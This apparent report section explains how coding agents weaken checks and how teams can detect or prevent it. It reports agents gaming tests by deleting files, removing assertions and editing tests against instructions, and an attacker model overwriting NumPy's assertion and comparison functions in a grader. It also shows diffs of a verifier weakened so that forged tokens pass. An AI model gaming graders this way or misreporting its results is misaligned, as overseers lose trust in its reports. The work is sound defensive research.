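Agents can also delete a whole file. *Fixed or Deleted?* tested a commercial checker that warns agents when they have removed a file that the pull request had added. Agents sometimes got rid of a defect by removing such a file or the feature in it. With the warning switched off, the number of runs where this happened rose from 7 to 19 of 125 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 0 to 17 for Fable 5.1. The study's author works for the company that sells the checker, but a separate program counted the removals. That program also counted a file as removed if only comments, braces,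 imports and similar lines remained. Agent and checker together cost an average of $0.17 to $1.73 per change, depending on the model.

### A weakened verifier and a harmless refactoring

Suppose the payroll project has five tests with one assertion each, for a valid token and for each of the four bad ones. The cryptographic library sometimes crashes on a badly formed signature, and somebody asks an agent to stop the crashes. The agent makes this change:

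```diff
-    if not signature_matches(token, public_key):
-        return False      # wrong signature
+    try:
+        if not signature_matches(token, public_key):
+            log.warning("wrong signature")
+    except Exception:
+        log.warning("signature not checked")
```

It also edits a test:

```diff
 def test_forged_token():
-    assert verify_token(FORGED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll") is False
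+    verify_token(FORGED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")   # must not crash
```

All five tests pass, and the crashes have stopped. But anyone can now forge a token.

Another agent solves the same problem by rewriting the verifier like this:

```python
def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
    try:
        claims = parse(token)
        return (signature_matches(token, public_key)
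                and now < claims["exp"]
                and claims["aud"] == audience)
    except Exception:
        return False
```

This version rejects all four bad tokens, as well as a token whose signature crashes the library. The agent also tidies the tests, replacing the five assertions with one for the valid token and one in a loop over the bad ones.

| Signal | Weakened verifier | Harmless refactoring |
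|---|---|---|
| Refusal sites | 4 to 3 | 4 to 2 |
| Assertions | 5 to 4 | 5 to 2 |
| Catch-all handlers | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The harmless change looks worse on the first two counts. An analyser that follows each handler to its end would find that only the refactored one ends in a refusal, but those two counts would still raise false alarms.

These signals are noisy in practice. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four coding agents work through small projects and screened 504 steps for removed assertion lines, new skip markers, and cases where the agent's version passed but the original tests failed. The screen flagged 45 steps, all for removed assertion lines (101 in total). The original tests never failed where the agent's version passed, so most of the 45 edits were probably harmless. Human changes would also raise such flags, since Milanese and colleagues found that human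 pull requests modify and delete tests more often than agent-supported ones of the same size.

### Running each version's tests on the other version's code

A stronger comparison runs the old tests on the new code and the new tests on the old code. The results are meaningful only if each version first passes its own tests.

| Old tests on new code | New tests on old code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
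| Pass | Pass | A refactoring, or a change that neither set of tests can detect |
| Pass | Fail | New behaviour with a test for it, and no loss that the old tests can detect |
| Fail | Pass | The tests became weaker to fit the new code, or somebody removed a feature and its tests |
| Fail | Fail | The requirement changed, or somebody copied expected values from the new output |

This distinguishes the two payroll changes. The old forged-token test fails on the weakened verifier, while the edited tests all pass on the old verifier. For the refactoring, both sets of tests pass on both versions.

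If the agent had changed `is False` to `is True` instead of removing the assertion, both runs would fail. They would also fail if the company had decided to accept tokens for an extra hour and someone had updated the code and tests to match. Only a person who knows the requirement can tell these cases apart.

The results have to be compared separately for each test. Suppose the agent that weakened the verifier had also added a test with the signature that used to crash it. That test fails on the old code, so the new tests as a whole now fail there, and the weakening looks like a change of requirement. It is still visible in the results for `test_forged_token` when they are read separately.

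The reason for each failure matters too. If a change renames `verify_token`, every old test fails because it can't find the function. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to identify the commit that introduced a fault. It examines why the failures occurred and what the commits changed, as well as the results.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) defines a "weak catch" as a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one. Meta's test generation system normally discards tests that fail on the change under review, because developers can't add a failing test to the project. Some of those discarded tests turned out to be weak catches. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) classifies a catch as strong only if the failure is a real fault rather than a false alarm.

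Passing the old tests is reassuring only if those tests run the changed lines. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents had changed in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. If the payroll project had only `test_valid_token`, the weakened verifier would pass it and the change would look like a refactoring. Deleting each refusal from the old verifier and rerunning its tests shows in advance which kinds of weakening they can detect.

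Running new tests on old code shows whether the tests depend on the change. *Multi-step SWE* tests each step's new requirements with cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent gets no credit for leaving its code unchanged. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) applies the idea to past bug fixes by restoring the faulty code and rerunning the test that came with the fix. In each of three Python packages, a high share of the tests failed, as they should. One test that still passed used an input that happened to satisfy both the old rule and the new one.

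*ADAPT* (2026) treats tests that pass on both versions as uninformative. That makes sense when the aim is to capture a change, but such tests are worth keeping when they cover a security check. For example, a new forged-token test passes on both versions if the verifier already works, but it can catch a later change that breaks the signature comparison.

The old version can also be wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) studies generated tests that enforce faulty behavior and tracks them through later changes to the project. The earlier payroll test, which expects `True` for a forged token, would fail if someone repaired the verifier, making the repair look like the fault.

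### Tests that the agent cannot change

Comparing versions detects a weakened test after the agent has written it. A team can also prevent the agent's edits from affecting the results, for example by having the build server restore the approved tests before every run. Telling the agent not to change the tests is weaker protection, since agents in *ImpossibleBench* edited tests despite such instructions.

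If an agent's code runs in the same process as the tests, it can weaken them even when the test files are protected. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to repair the astronomy library Astropy. At first, the agent could replace the genuine tests with its own copies. After the grader began to accept only the repaired file, an attacking model used that file to replace NumPy's assertion function with one that did nothing. A separate comparison function stopped this until the attacker found and overwrote that function too. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the program early.

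*Multi-step SWE* rebuilds the agent's program from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected answers or write the score. Before these protections were added, a background process could write a perfect score, and a planted Java class could report that every test had passed.

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, make it harder to pass with code that fits only the known tests, and they also reveal misunderstandings. In one *Multi-step SWE* task, an agent's web-page layout program passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. Dhuri reports a disagreement that is harder to judge. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and its own tests passed, yet its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. It had followed a general rules file that asked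 for an extra safeguard against repeated requests, which the task didn't mention. Dhuri based the hidden tests on his own reading that the task took priority over the rules file.

Counting the tests that ran takes much less work. *Multi-step SWE* gives no credit for a step if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares. *RepoClean* (2026) counts a test file as passing only if at least one of its tests passes, so a file whose tests are all skipped doesn't count. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) compares the count with earlier runs and requires a person to approve any drop. In one of the paper's scripted attacks, the agent broke the code and replaced the test that would have caught the error with a placeholder. The remaining tests passed and a careless reviewer approved the change, but Assay blocked it because fewer tests had run.

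Assay blocked all nine scripted attacks and allowed the three honest changes, although the same people designed the checks and the attacks. Assay counts tests without identifying them, so it would miss the weakened payroll test, because five tests ran both before and after the change. Tiwari and colleagues propose tracking each test individually.

Code and tests are less likely to contain the same mistake if they have different authors. In a *Multi-step SWE* task to build a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of a command to match a test it had written, although the standard in its workspace specified the opposite order. Assay similarly bars anyone from approving their own claim that the tests pass. But as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge, a separate reviewer can still accept weak tests, and two models from the same company may miss the same errors.

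### Automatic hardening, and a reviewer that blocks vacuous checks

The Astropy repairs came from an automatic procedure that Zeng, Zhong and colleagues built to strengthen the programs that grade agents. It first moves the grading program, or verifier, into a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's finished work. One model then attacks the verifier with full access to its source code. If an attack succeeds, a model proposes a repair, which must pass three tests:

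1. A reviewing model compares the versions before and after the repair. It blocks vacuous checks, hidden tests, and the removal or weakening of a check without an equal or stronger replacement. It allows a better check to replace a fragile one, and an over-strict check to become looser.
2. Known good solutions must still pass.
3. A model that hasn't seen the verifier or the reference solution must be able to solve the task.

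The last test caught a faulty repair to a verifier. All 11 known solutions had passed the repaired verifier, but it no longer received a file that a new, legitimate solution needed.

The researchers used the small model GPT-5.6 Luna to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and then tested the results with stronger models. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task:

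| Attempts that earned full marks | Original | Separate sandbox | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without the verifier's source | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with the verifier's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Hardening helps a great deal against an agent that can't read the verifier, but at least one of the three attacks still succeeded on 72% of the tasks when the agent could read it. The researchers chose tasks that Luna could solve and attack, so the original rates don't measure how vulnerable Terminal Bench is as a whole.

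The reviewer's contribution seems small. When it was removed, attacks succeeded slightly more often (13.7% of the time without the source and 66.3% with it), and honest attempts passed 93.5% of the time. Removing all three tests of the repairs was much more harmful, cutting the pass rate for honest attempts to 71.2%. The results don't show how many vacuous checks the reviewer blocked, so they are weak evidence about that rule. Hardening cost an average of $1.45 per task, not counting the reviewer's model calls, and $4.42 on a benchmark of GPU code.

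*Multi-step SWE* reports which attacks succeeded before each safeguard but gives no overall success rate or cost. Its most relevant safeguard for hollow checks is to include programs that must stop with an error in the tests for a Lua interpreter. An interpreter whose `assert` never fails then can't pass by running every program to the end.

### Combining the methods by cost

A team could start with the cheapest methods and save the expensive ones for changes that justify them:

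| When | Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once per check | One valid input, and one bad input for each refusal | Five tokens for the payroll verifier |
| Every change | Lint rules, source analysis, change signals and a count of the tests | Usually no model calls |
| Changes to checks or their tests | Old tests on new code, and new tests on old code | Two extra test runs |
| Changes to checks | Deleting each refusal in turn | Four test runs for the payroll verifier; under six minutes for Hill's 143 refusals |
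| Changes to important checks | Review by an agent, then approval by a person | Model fees and the person's time |
| Occasionally | A language model's audit of the whole application | A median of $44 per run with ABSENTIA, plus time to sort out false alarms |
| A few critical, stable functions | Formal proof, with a person reviewing the specification | Hours of supervision or more |

Automatic hardening is worth adding if agents train or compete against the same verifier many times, because they then have many chances to find a weakness.

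A team that starts with code it didn't write should use these methods in a different order. Comparing versions can't find checks that have always passed, so the team should first analyse the source, give each check inputs it should reject, and delete the code that rejects them once. After that, the old tests are a useful reference for later changes.
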